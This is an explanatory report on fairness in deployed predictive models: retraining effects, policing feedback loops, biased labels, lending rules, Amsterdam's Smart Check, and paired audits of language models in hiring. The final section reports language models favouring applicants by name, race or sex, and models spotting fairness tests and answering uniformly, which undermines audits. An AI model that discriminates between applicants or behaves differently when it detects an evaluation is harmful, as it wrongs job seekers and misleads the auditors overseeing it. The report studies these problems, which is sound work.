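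The government's acceptance of Meta's system suggests that, in 2022, it saw no legal obstacle to measuring groups in aggregate and adjusting ad delivery without using individuals' traits. Other companies can't rely on that, because a settlement sets no precedent and the Justice Department has since come to oppose disparate-impact liability. In the EU, the exception in the AI Act lets companies process sensitive data to correct bias, but it does not settle whether they may treat two applicants differently. For a US employer, the least risky course is probably to train several models without protected traits, use group data only to compare them before launch, and record why the chosen model predicts job performance as well as the others.

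## Does retraining keep a model fair?

Operators usually update a deployed model because its predictions have become less accurate, not to make it fairer. Some of these updates narrow a fairness gap and others widen one, and nobody has yet found a reliable way to predict which will happen.

An operator can recalibrate a model's scores or retrain the model, which means fitting it again. *One Goodness-of-Fit Test Is Not Enough* (Ebrahim, El-Kotory and Hussein, 2026) matches each kind of error in a risk score to the smallest update that corrects it.

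| What is wrong with the scores | Lightest update that repairs it |
|---|---|
| All too high or all too low | Shift every score |
| Too extreme or too cautious | Shift the scores, and stretch or shrink their spread |
| Wrong by amounts that vary along the scale | Recalibrate with a flexible curve |
| Wrong in different ways for people with the same score | Revise the model itself |

Recalibration cannot repair the error in the last row, because it gives everyone with the same old score the same new score. Suppose a man and a woman both score 10%, but the true risk is 12% for people like him and 6% for people like her. Any new score they share will be wrong for at least one of them.

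Recalibration is still a sensible routine choice when the goal is overall performance. In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, refitting never outperformed recalibration and often needed much more data to match it. Reports of full retraining are rare, at least in medicine, where *Regulating AI Adaptation* found that fewer than 2% of the AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration were reported to have been retrained on new data.

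### Why a better average can mean a wider gap

Routine updates usually minimise the average error over everyone, so a large group counts for more than a small one. Suppose a hospital's model gives every surgical patient a 20% risk of complications. The true risk is now 16% in group A, which has 900 patients, and 24% in group B, which has 100. If the hospital can only shift all the scores together, moving them to the overall rate of 16.8% minimises the average squared error.

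| | Group A | Group B | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 4 points too high | 4 points too low | 16 |
| After the update | 0.8 points too high | 7.2 points too low | 5.8 |

The average squared error falls by 64%, but group B's error grows by 80%. Moving every score by the same amount can't remove the 8-point difference between the two groups' errors. It only determines which group has the larger error. With 500 patients in each group, the scores would stay at 20%.

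An operator who retrains to close a gap has to change what the training rewards, for example with the weights and penalties described in the previous section. The operator can also minimise the error of whichever group the model serves worst, but in this example that would keep the score at 20% and deny group A a large improvement. To serve both groups well, the model needs an input that distinguishes their risks. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) presents a worst-case method that gives extra weight to records with large errors, so the developer does not need to know each person's group.

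They also showed that repeated retraining can make a fair model unfair if badly served people leave. In their simplest example, a service gives all its users the same number. Half of them want −1 and half want +1, so an answer of 0 serves both groups equally well. If chance makes one group slightly larger, retraining moves the answer towards what that group wants. More people in the other group then leave, and the next retraining moves the answer further. Whether this spiral starts depends on how readily people leave. It is plausible for a speech recogniser, but much less so for a tax office, whose users can't go elsewhere.

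### Ten years of surgery on US veterans

Davis and colleagues tested routine model updates on 1,739,666 surgical cases at US Department of Veterans Affairs facilities between 2013 and 2023. They developed three random forests, models that combine many decision trees, using 172,345 cases from 2013. The forests predicted whether a patient would die, have an unplanned readmission or develop pneumonia within 30 days. The design followed a risk calculator that the American College of Surgeons offers to doctors and patients, and race was not an input.

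The researchers then measured performance by race and sex every quarter from 2014 to 2023, both for the original models and for versions they kept up to date. Software tracked calibration across all patients, raised an alert when it deteriorated, and used recent cases to choose the smallest adequate update. The software could leave the model unchanged or apply any of the three recalibrations in the table above, but it could not refit the model, so the study does not show what full retraining would have done.

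Updating restored both accuracy and calibration in the readmission model. In the other two models, it stabilised calibration but did not restore accuracy. Its effects on fairness were less consistent. The gap between the sexes in accuracy (the share of patients the model classified correctly) grew in all three original models.

| Model | Recalibrations | Accuracy gap between women and men, with updating |
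|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 6 | Returned almost to its original size |
| Mortality | 2 | Grew less, but did not return to its original size |
| Pneumonia | 4 | Grew about as much as without updating |

(In their discussion, Davis and colleagues write that updating eased the growth of the pneumonia gap somewhat, but their results show no detectable effect, with p-values of 0.73 to 0.75.)

Updating the pneumonia model left a larger calibration gap between men and women in later years than leaving it unchanged. The original model's calibration got worse for men and stayed stable for women, which narrowed the gap. Recalibration restored the gap because it helped men more. The researchers think it did so because men made up 91% of the cases. The larger gap is hard to call a harm to women, since the gap had narrowed only because predictions for men got worse.

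Updating left the racial gaps in the readmission model about the same. In the pneumonia model, accuracy fell faster for Black patients than for white patients. Updating improved accuracy for both groups but did not close the gap that had opened.

Accuracy is also a poor guide to which patients a model serves worse. In 2013, all three models were 9 to 13 points more accurate for women than for men, but the true positive rate for women was 14 points lower in the readmission model and 18 points lower in the pneumonia model. Women had fewer complications, so a model could be right about most of them while missing a larger share of those who needed attention. Updating the readmission model made it more accurate by flagging fewer patients, but it also missed more of those who were readmitted, and its true positive rate across all patients fell below its 2013 level.

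Although the study is large, some of these estimates rest on few events. Women had about 3,700 operations a quarter and a death rate below the overall 1%, so there were fewer than 40 deaths among them each quarter. The researchers call the work exploratory. They used a stricter significance threshold than usual but did not correct for the many trends they tested.

Their trigger for updating was a change in calibration across all patients, which can miss errors that differ between people with the same score. In simulations by Ebrahim and colleagues, the standard Hosmer–Lemeshow calibration test detected such errors in 46% to 58% of datasets, compared with 96% to 100% for a procedure designed to look for them. A trigger based on accuracy can prompt an update even when the fairness gap is stable. In *Retiring Adult* (2021), models trained on 2014 US census data became less accurate on most tasks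 over the next four years, while their gaps in true positive rates barely changed.

### Refitting on old data or new

An operator that retrains a model has to decide how much past data to use. Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, compared four policies on data from 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes. Their models predicted which weeks would have more than three long episodes of very high blood sugar. The researchers split each of four datasets into six batches by date. Under three of the policies, they retrained after each batch on all past data, on the latest batch only, or on a random sample of past data about the size of one batch. Under the fourth, they kept the first model.

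These are the average gaps in true positive rates, in percentage points:

| Groups compared by | No retraining | Latest batch | Random sample of the past | All past data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 21 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Age | 16 | 17 | 13 | 12 |
| Caregiver's education | 25 | 20 | 15 | 17 |
| Caregiver's income | 19 | 19 | 17 | 17 |

Bilionis and colleagues conclude that retraining on the latest batch of data consistently made disparities worse, but their figures are more mixed. Retraining on the latest batch gave larger gaps for age, education and income than retraining on all past data, but it gave the smallest gap of any policy for sex. Except for age, the gaps were also no larger than those of a model that was not retrained.

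The random sample contained about as many records as a single batch, yet the model trained on it had gaps close to those of the model trained on all past data. It was also nearly as good at ranking risky weeks above safe ones. It did so 64% to 65% of the time, compared with 60% to 61% for the model trained on the latest batch and 50% for guessing. This suggests that the latest batch did worse because its patients were too alike or too unusual, and not just because there were few of them.

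The evidence is limited, however. The datasets had 99 to 181 participants each, so a batch held only about 17 to 30 people, and with so few people, chance can produce large gaps. The table of results also has no margins of error.

Retraining can also change individual predictions while the averages stay the same. Predictions were unstable from one round to the next for 5.4% of participants from lower-income households and 3.6% of those from higher-income ones. The study was small, so this difference amounts to only a few people. Using all past data gave the most stable predictions overall.

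Old training data can make a model worse when conditions have changed. On US mortgage records, *FEAMOE* (2022) found that accuracy fell and fairness gaps grew as the training data got older, and that sampling evenly from all previous years did not help. A lender in a fast-changing market may therefore need recent data, though a clinic with few patients may do better with a longer history. An operator can test models trained on different time windows against records from a later period before choosing a window.

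### More data and new inputs

Adding data from elsewhere can also help some groups and hurt others. In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) trained models on 1,000 intensive-care patients from one US hospital, then added 1,000 from another, and repeated this across 12 hospitals. At one hospital, new data from any source raised accuracy overall and for white and Black patients, but almost always lowered it for patients whose ethnicity was recorded as "other". Adding data from hospitals with a larger share of patients from a group did not reliably help that group. Each test set had only 400 patients, so some of the variation among small groups is probably noise. *When More is Less* (2023) similarly found that adding a second hospital's data lowered accuracy for the worst-served group in 43% of cases.

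A new input can cause a different problem if only some people have it. Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, studied 78,475 emergency department visits. Their original model estimated each patient's chance of hospital admission from vital signs and other information available within three hours of arrival. They refitted the model once on the same inputs and once with laboratory results added for patients who had them. They then listed the 20% of visits with the highest scores, as a hospital might when deciding whom to see first.

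With laboratory results, the list included more of the patients who were eventually admitted. But it included only 4.2% of admitted patients who had no results yet, compared with 18.8% after ordinary retraining. At a second hospital, the figures were 4.9% and 22.6%. The list had a fixed length, and sicker patients were more likely to have had tests, so patients with results took most of the places. A sick patient who had not yet been tested could drop off the list even if their condition had not changed.

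Untested patients are not a protected group, but the share of patients with test results differed by race, and the loss appeared in every race, age and sex group the researchers checked. The updated model was better calibrated even for the patients it moved down the list, so a calibration check would not have revealed the problem. Guaranteeing untested patients the share of places they would have had after ordinary retraining reversed most or all of the loss and made the list as a whole barely worse. A lender that starts using bank-account data that only some applicants provide could have the same problem, and could check for it in the same way.

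### How to tell whether an update helped

As in Cook County, a simple before-and-after comparison can mislead because other things may have changed too. Suppose a bank's gap in true positive rates falls from 10 points to 6 in the year after an update. If the old model would have had a gap of 4 points on the new applicants, the update made the gap 2 points wider than it would otherwise have been.

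A bank can avoid this problem by keeping the old model and running both versions on the same new applicants, which is called a paired comparison. For each period it calculates

change due to the update = gap with the updated model − gap with the old model,

ignoring which group each gap favours, and then averages the results. A negative average means that updating narrowed the gap. The applicants must not have played any part in training or in the decision to update, and the bank must know their outcomes, including for people it refused.

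Ceross and Zhu tested how often such comparisons give the right answer. They simulated 20 histories in which an operator updated a model at fixed intervals, and audited each history 100 times. Every audit covered ten periods with 1,250 people in each. The auditor reported a change in the true positive rate gap only if the whole 95% interval lay more than half a point from zero.

Whether an auditor found a narrower gap depended on how they calculated the interval. One common approach resamples the audit records thousands of times and recalculates the change in the gap each time. The "percentile" method takes the middle 95% of these results, while the "basic" method flips that range around the original estimate. If the estimate is −1.4 points and the percentile range runs from −2.0 to 0.4, the basic range runs from −3.2 to −0.8. The two ranges are equally wide, but only the basic range excludes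 zero, so only an auditor using that method would report a narrower gap.

| Method | Correct | Wrong | Inconclusive | Wrong, as a share of conclusive audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 78 | 3 | 1,919 | 3.7% |
| Basic | 376 | 43 | 1,581 | 10.3% |
| Basic, smaller resamples | 508 | 64 | 1,428 | 11.2% |

The percentile method was inconclusive in 96% of the 2,000 audits. The basic method reached nearly five times as many correct conclusions but 14 times as many wrong ones, and 13 of those wrong conclusions were of a reduction that did not exist or was too small to count. In one audit, the update widened the gap by 2.1 points, but the estimate was a reduction of 1.9. The percentile method was inconclusive, while the version with smaller resamples indicated a reduction.

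Small samples can also make an update look fairer than it is. As in monitoring, chance inflates the average measured gap when the true gap is near zero, but has less effect when the true gap is large. Suppose the old model has no gap and the updated one has a gap of 5 points. With 25 relevant people in one group and 100 in the other, the measured increase will average only about 0.9 points. With 500 and 2,000, it will average about 3. Averaging over more periods reduces the noise but does not correct this underestimate, so an auditor can become very confident in a figure that is too low.

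A smaller gap also doesn't always mean better treatment. Ceross and Zhu also compared updated and old models that predicted employment from US census records. When every record counted equally, updating narrowed the average gap in false positive rates between Black and white people by 0.7 points but raised the rate for Black people by 0.6 points. When they weighted records by the number of people each represented, updating widened the gap by 0.5 points. An auditor should therefore choose the weights and the smallest change that matters before looking at the results, and report each group's rates as well as the gap. The simulations used only one type of model, so their error rates may not carry over to other systems.

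### Auditing a model that may change

A full audit can take months, and the owner may want to replace the model before it ends. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) studies how much data an auditor needs in that situation. The auditor sees a random sample of the current model's decisions and knows the class of models, F, that the owner might switch to. The auditor has to estimate the gap in selection rates and find a model in F with nearly the same gap. The paper calls this weak auditing and uses "strong auditing" for finding every such model.

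Their main result is that the data needed for weak auditing grows with the variety of ways in which the possible replacements could treat the two groups. In its simplest form,

m ≥ c × SP(F) / ε².

Here m is the number of sampled decisions, c is a constant and ε is the error the auditor will accept in the gap. SP(F), the "statistical parity dimension", measures how many distinct patterns of treatment the models in F can produce across the two groups. Halving the acceptable error quadruples the minimum amount of data. Ajarra and Basu also give a method that needs roughly this much, apart from a logarithmic factor. If SP(F) is infinite, no amount of data is enough, so an owner who reserves the right to switch to any model at all can't get this kind of assurance in advance.

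The result is easier to apply when F is a finite list of models. The auditor then needs on the order of

(18 / ε²) × ln(8 × number of models / δ)

decisions, where δ is the acceptable chance of failure. With an error of 5 points, a 5% chance of failure and 1,000 possible models, this comes to about 86,000 decisions. A list of a million models would need about 136,000, so lengthening the list costs much less than demanding more precision. For comparison, estimating the gap of one fixed model to within 5 points takes about 770 people per group by the usual approximation. The formula allows for the worst case, and real audits may need far less. In one experiment on COMPAS data, 1,000 labelled decisions gave an estimate that was off by 2.3 points, although the paper's text puts the error below half a point.

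The theory covers selection rates but not error rates, and it assumes the new model will face the same population as the old one. If a group's base rate changes, a replacement that matched the old model's gap during the audit may no longer match it. The auditor would then need a new sample, even if the owner chose a model from the approved list.

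## Which fairness problems can retraining not fix?

Retraining can leave a fairness problem in place or make it worse if the model's earlier decisions shaped its training data or if its objective is wrong. Other problems lie outside the model, in how staff use it or in the decision to deploy it at all.

### Feedback from the system's own decisions

When a model determines where an agency looks, it also affects what the agency finds, and those findings become the next training data. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses this loop in a simplified police force, where one officer visits either district A or district B each day. The chance of visiting a district equals its share of the crimes recorded so far, and a crime is recorded only if the officer is there to find it.

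Suppose the two districts have equal crime, so the officer finds a crime on half of all days in either one. The old records hold 60 crimes for A and 40 for B, perhaps because police used to patrol A more. On average, the records then grow like this:

| Days of patrols | Recorded in A | Recorded in B | Gap | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 60% |
| 100 | 90 | 60 | 30 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 360 | 240 | 120 | 60% |
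| 10,000 | 3,060 | 2,040 | 1,020 | 60% |

The gap in recorded crimes grows from 20 to 1,020, and A keeps getting 60% of the patrols even though it has no more crime than B. The extra data also makes the mistake look better supported. An analyst who treated the records as a random sample of crimes would calculate a margin of error of about 10 points for A's share at the start and about 1 point at the end.

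In any single city, early luck can move A's share before it settles. With starting records of 60 and 40, A's long-run share falls between about 50% and 69% in 95% of cases. With starting records of 6 and 4, the range is 30% to 86%.

If the crime rates differ even slightly, one district eventually gets all the patrols. Ensign and colleagues prove that this happens to B if the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. But it can take a very long time. By the same equations, if the districts start with equal records, B's records must grow roughly 31 billion-fold before it gets 90% of the patrols. The shift is much faster when the rates are further apart and old records are gradually removed. In a simulation based on estimated drug use in Oakland, California, with 1% of the records removed each day, one district was getting nearly all the patrols within 1,000 days. It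 would have gotten 57% if patrols had been proportional to drug use.

Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, because they enter the records regardless of where officers patrol. If these reports and the crimes that patrols discover count equally, the paper's formula gives the same Oakland district about 60% of patrols, close to the correct 57%. This assumes that residents report crimes at the true rate and that patrols do not affect how much they report. All of this evidence comes from mathematics and simulation, so it shows how a loop can arise but not how much loops have affected real police forces.

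One response is to choose some cases at random and learn only from those. Suppose the officer finds a crime on 30% of days in the busier district and 10% in the quieter one. Going to the busier district every day yields 30 finds in 100 days, and choosing the district by coin toss on one day in ten yields 29. The loss is small, but detecting the difference reliably takes about 60 random days in each district, or more than three years in total. Random choices are also much harder to defend when they decide what happens to a person. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives the example of a coin toss that decides bail. A court could use chance only to release some people it would otherwise have detained, but the public would then bear the risk.

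Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the records instead. If the officer goes to A on 60% of days and B on 40%, the police keep a random 40% of the crimes found in A and 60% of those found in B. In 100 days the officer finds about 30 crimes in A and 20 in B, and the police keep about 12 from each. In simulations with PredPol, a commercial policing product, this correction brought predictions close to the true crime ratio, though they remained noisy. It works only if every district has some chance of a visit and officers are equally good at finding and recording crime in both places.

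### Biased labels

If officers record minor offences in one district and ignore them in the other, the labels are biased, and correcting for the number of patrols will not help. In a simple example, caseworkers review 1,000 benefit applications from each of two groups, and 100 in each group contain a real problem. The caseworkers catch all of these, but they also flag 90 sound applications from group B. The agency then trains a model that reproduces their labels perfectly.

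| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications with a real problem | 100 | 100 |
| Applications the caseworkers marked | 100 | 190 |
| False positive rate, judged by the caseworkers' labels | 0% | 0% |
| True false positive rate | 0% | 10% |

The model would get a perfect result on a test of new applications labelled by the same caseworkers. A penalty on unequal error rates would change nothing, because the measured rates are already equal. Retraining on ten times as many applications would only make the model's estimate of group B's problem rate, 19%, more precise.

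To find the error, the agency needs a label that does not depend on the original judgement. It could have other reviewers re-examine a random sample of applications with the names, nationalities and first decisions hidden. Among 100 marked applications from group B, they would find about 47 with nothing wrong. They should also re-examine some unmarked applications, because caseworkers can be too lenient with one group as well as too harsh with another. Even careful relabelling does not help if the label measures the wrong thing, as cost did in the care-management algorithm.

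### Rules that harm people later

A fairness rule can also backfire after the decision. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018; not the Liu of the property tax study) gives the example of a bank that must approve loans at the same rate for two groups. A borrower who repays gains 75 points of credit score, and one who defaults loses 150. A loan therefore raises a person's expected score only if their chance of repaying exceeds two in three.

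Suppose group B has 1,000 members, of whom 200 have a 90% chance of repaying a loan, 200 have a 70% chance and 600 have a 50% chance. A bank lends first to the members most likely to repay.

| Share of group B with loans | Chance that the last 200 borrowers repay | Change in the group's average score |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | +10.5 |
| 40% | 70% | +12.0 |
| 60% | 50% | +4.5 |
| 80% | 50% | −3.0 |

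If a bad loan costs the bank four times what a good one earns, the bank breaks even at an 80% chance of repayment and will choose to lend to 20% of a poorer group. A rule that raised that share to 40% would help the group, but one that raised it to 80%, to match a richer group, would leave the poorer group's average credit score lower than if nobody in it had borrowed. Retraining under the same rule would not fix this, because the bank already lends to the same share of each group and the harm appears only in later credit records. Those records would lower the poorer group's scores at the next retraining, and the bank would have to lend to people even less likely to repay to keep the shares equal.

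Liu and colleagues applied their model to 301,536 US credit scores from 2003. With the four-to-one cost ratio, equal lending rates lowered the average score of Black borrowers, while equal true positive rates did not lower it and affected it about as much as maximising profit did. With a ratio of ten to one, neither rule caused a decline. A bank facing that ratio lends only to people with at least a 91% chance of repaying, so it refuses many more applicants whom a loan would help. Liu and colleagues also show that fairness rules are more likely to help when the bank underestimates a group's ability to repay.

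The model used real scores but assumed the 75-point gain and 150-point loss. It also counted a refusal as harmless, although someone refused by a bank may turn to a more expensive lender. The model is therefore a reason to check what happens to borrowers, but weak evidence that equal lending rates would hurt them in practice.

Valdrighi and colleagues ask instead when a fairer policy benefits both sides. Under a rule that never lowers any group's acceptance rate, giving fairness enough weight can also leave the lender better off if applicants at the lender's break-even point become better prospects after getting a loan than after a refusal. If the rule may also lower the better-off group's acceptance rate, the lender's gains on one group must outweigh its losses on the other. They also warn lenders against measuring success by accuracy. If bad loans cut some borrowers' chance of repaying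 from 50% to 10%, the accuracy of predictions about them will rise from 50% to 90%, although the borrowers are worse off.

An operator could instead aim directly at the later outcome. Liu and colleagues suggest choosing the lending rate that most raises the disadvantaged group's average score within a limit on lost profit. In the example that rate is 40%, but the second 200 loans would lose as much as the first 200 earn, so a bank with a tighter limit would stop earlier. This requires a good forecast of how loans affect people. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) replaces the forecasting formula with past data on what followed an existing model's decisions, such as changes in people's savings. Few operators will have such data unless they started tracking people years earlier.

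### Closing a gap by making one group worse off

Suppose 100 people in each of two groups will develop lung cancer, and a screening model identifies 90 of them in group A and 70 in group B. The developer lowers group B's threshold until the model finds 80, and decides that lowering it further would cause too many needless scans. The developer could still equalize the true positive rates by raising group A's threshold until the model finds only 80 there too, but ten people in group A would lose their early diagnosis without any benefit to group B.

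*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) uses the term "levelling down" for making groups equal by making results worse for the better-off group. It traces the problem to software that selects the most accurate model with equal rates across groups. Suppose a model flags people for cancer scans and catches a smaller share of cancers in group B than in group A. In both groups, one in 20 people near the threshold will develop cancer. Flagging 20 more people in group B catches one more cancer but adds 19 false alarms, a net loss of 18 correct labels. Unflagging 20 people in group A misses one more cancer but removes 19 false alarms, a net gain of 18. Both changes narrow the gap, but software that maximises accuracy will favour the second, even though a missed cancer is far worse than a needless scan.

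Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from the Fairlearn and AIF360 toolkits. The gaps between groups shrank partly because the worse-served group did better and partly because the better-served group did worse. The tests did not establish whether the losses were avoidable. Mittelstadt and colleagues also cite a computer vision study by Zietlow and colleagues, in which most methods narrowed the gap in true positive rates by lowering the average rate for every group.

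Their alternative is to set a minimum rate for each group instead of requiring equal rates. With a minimum of 85%, the model would still find 90 cancers in group A and would have to find 85 in group B. This would lead to more needless scans and leave a gap of five points between the groups.

The opposing view is that equality has value in itself. A strict egalitarian would say that abolishing public housing makes its distribution better in one respect, because nobody then has less of it than anyone else. Few philosophers care about equality alone, and most egalitarians would weigh this gain against the harm to tenants. Some fairness researchers do take a strict line on prediction errors, arguing that nobody could adequately justify distributing them unequally. That position seems very hard to defend in cancer screening, but it is more persuasive when supply is limited. If a hospital has only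 1,000 scans to give, more scans for group B must mean fewer for group A, so one group gains because the other loses. Mittelstadt and colleagues object only to losses that help nobody, so their objection does not cover this case.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of the cases it investigated, and it wanted the model to avoid bias and outperform its caseworkers. According to the Pulitzer Center, the city released several versions of the model, with data on real applicants, to Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. The fullest account is Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

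The model used 15 inputs, such as income, assets, housing and earlier benefits, but not sex or nationality. It flagged applications that scored above 0.56. Investigators could then demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes, though a flag did not mean automatic rejection. The training labels came from past investigations, and the city admitted that these labels were open to subjective interpretation. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

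The original model's results by nationality depended heavily on the measure:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

On the last measure, the model was harder on Dutch applicants. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. But the figures imply that 60% of non-Dutch applicants and 47% of Dutch ones were labeled "investigation worthy". So even if the city had cut the share of all non-Dutch applicants who were wrongly flagged to 13.7%, the model would still have flagged 34% of the non-Dutch applicants who did not need investigating, compared with 26% of the Dutch ones.

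The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. Non-Dutch applicants were 30% more likely than Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The model was more biased against vulnerable groups overall than the caseworkers were. The caseworkers instead wrongly investigated women more often than men and, apparently, Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

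The city then reweighted the training data to weaken the link between non-Western nationality and the "investigation worthy" label. This almost eliminated the gap between Western and non-Western applicants on the city's chosen measure. Other gaps widened, including the one for parents caring for children full-time, who had already been more likely than others to be wrongly flagged.

In 2023 the city piloted the reweighted model on all incoming applications, from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, or April to July according to the city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and investigators were barely more likely to find a problem than before. In late November 2023 the city announced that it was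 shelving the project. The register entry, last edited in September 2025, marks the model as out of use but still lists fairer treatment and better selection among its advantages.

The model probably flagged too many people because most cases in its training data were positive, while few applicants were. A higher threshold could have reduced the number of flags, but would not necessarily have removed the bias. Nobody has established why the bias reversed. The applicants may have changed since the earlier test, or the reversal may be partly chance. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women had applied, and the model had wrongly flagged 50 of the men and 61 of the women, the 22% difference would not have been statistically significant. During the pilot, the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. Lighthouse Reports relied on totals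 that the city calculated, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

Withdrawing the model was still reasonable. Even if the new bias was partly noise, the model had failed to reduce investigations, which was the main benefit that might have justified its risks. But withdrawal returned the screening to caseworkers whose own decisions had shown a bias against women, so it did not make the screening fair.

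### Problems outside the model

Retraining can hide a fault in how staff use a model. In the earlier example, caseworkers cleared 30 of 100 flagged people in one group without investigating them, but only 10 of 100 in the other. A developer could make the investigations equal by having the model flag only 78 people from the second group, so that about 70 from each were investigated. This correction would fail as soon as the caseworkers changed, and they would still be less willing to clear flagged people in the second group. A better remedy is to compare clearance rates and have staff record their reasons. For Smart Check, the city wrote instructions and planned training to stop employees trusting the flags too much, and it assigned the initial check, the investigation and the final decision to different people. Such precautions also protect the next model, because when staff simply agree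 with a flag, the old model's output becomes a new training label.

No change to the model can fix a system that should not exist. Ragnedda and Ruiu point out that a statistically balanced system can still serve a punitive welfare policy. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how Amsterdam consulted a council of welfare recipients, which sharply criticised its project. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes research in which benefit recipients rejected the use of AI in welfare decisions, and offering them a right of appeal hardly changed their minds.

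Recipients' opposition is not enough reason to abandon a model, because the alternatives also harm people. Suppose one application in ten contains a problem. An agency that picks applications at random treats every group alike, but it must investigate 3,000 people to find 300 problems, and 2,700 of those people did nothing wrong. A model that is right about 30% of the people it flags would find the same number of problems with only 700 people investigated needlessly. The agency could reasonably argue for keeping a model that good, provided that the 700 do not come mostly from one group. The agency might also prevent many of the problems by making the application form clearer.

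An agency can weigh these options only if it measures them. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare-fraud model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. The city has since abandoned the model. In *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes write that its burden fell hardest on migrant mothers in deprived areas. They argue that anyone who had examined the model's input categories against the history of Dutch welfare could have identified the bias before the city used it.

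## How are language models audited and corrected for bias?

Amsterdam's welfare model had 15 inputs, one score and one threshold, so the city could count the people it flagged. A language model is harder to audit. An employer can ask the same model to rate a CV, rank it against others, suggest a salary or draft a rejection letter, and fair results on one task don't guarantee fair results on another. The employer also writes the prompt, and adding a few sentences can create a gap between groups. The supplier can also alter or replace the model without the employer retraining anything.

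Most employers rent access to a language model and can't inspect how it works. But they can give it the same CV thousands of times with small changes, which nobody could do with a human recruiter.

### The paired test

In a paired test, an auditor submits the same CV or question twice, changing only a detail that signals group membership, such as the applicant's name or the dialect of a written answer. Economists have long tested human employers this way with fictitious applications. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, applied the method to 14 language models, with 24,024 pairs per model for race. Each request combined details of a real US job posting with an invented applicant, and the model had to answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. The race gap is

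selection rate for White names − selection rate for Black names = (b − c) / number of pairs.

Here b counts the pairs in which the model selected only the applicant with the White-sounding name, and c counts those in which it selected only the one with the Black-sounding name. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5, released in 2023, b was 953 and c was 443, which gives a gap of 2.1 percentage points. McNemar's test ignores the pairs with matching decisions and checks whether the others split evenly:

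(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186.

If names made no difference, this figure would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

Pairing greatly reduces the data an audit needs, because differences between applicants' qualifications cancel out. GPT-3.5 treated the two applicants differently in only 5.8% of pairs, so about 1,000 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting its gap. An auditor who compared separate groups of real applicants, half of whom passed, would need about 8,700 people in each group for the same chance of detecting the gap.

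The average gap can hide many individual changes. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black applicants by 3.0 points overall, but its decision changed with the name in 15% of pairs. These figures imply that about 2,180 pairs favoured the Black applicant and 1,460 favoured the White one. Some of these changes may be random, because a model can give different answers to identical prompts, so Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, also repeated some prompts unchanged.

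Names are an imperfect signal of race, since they also suggest education, income and citizenship. In *AgentFairBench* (2026), two models given only a name rated people with Hispanic-sounding names as foreign-born 70% and 100% of the time, compared with at most 10% for Black- and White-sounding names. A penalty for Hispanic names could therefore reflect assumptions about immigration. Sending more requests does not solve this problem, and 10,000 requests that use the same six names mainly show how a model treats those six names.

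Models can also often tell when they are being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, asked five current models to rank four copies of an application that differed only in the name. When later asked what the request was for, the models described it as a fairness test 89% of the time. They ranked all four copies equally every time, but they did the same when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, so the result is weak evidence about racial bias. The researchers got more informative results by spreading the names evenly across stronger and weaker applications. The models described only 2% of these comparisons as fairness tests.

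Even a well-disguised paired test can't detect a rule that applies to everyone but affects groups unequally, such as rejecting anyone with a career break, so the employer still needs to compare groups' selection rates among its real applicants.

### Which groups do current models favour?

Studies published in 2024 mostly tested models that are now old. Keita and colleagues summarise several of them. In one, models favoured White over Hispanic applicants when writing hiring emails. In another, models suggested less prestigious jobs for people who wrote in African American English, and in a third, they favoured names typical of White women.

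In the tests by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5 was the only model that favoured White applicants, and also the only one that favoured men. These are the results for some of the models, with gaps in percentage points:

| Model | Favoured by race | Favoured by sex |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | White, 2.1 | Men, 1.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | Women, 5.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Black, 1.0 | Women, 2.1 |
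| Gemma-4-31B | Black, 0.7 | Women, 0.2 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | Black, 0.4 | No clear gap |
| GPT-5.4-mini | No clear gap | No clear gap |

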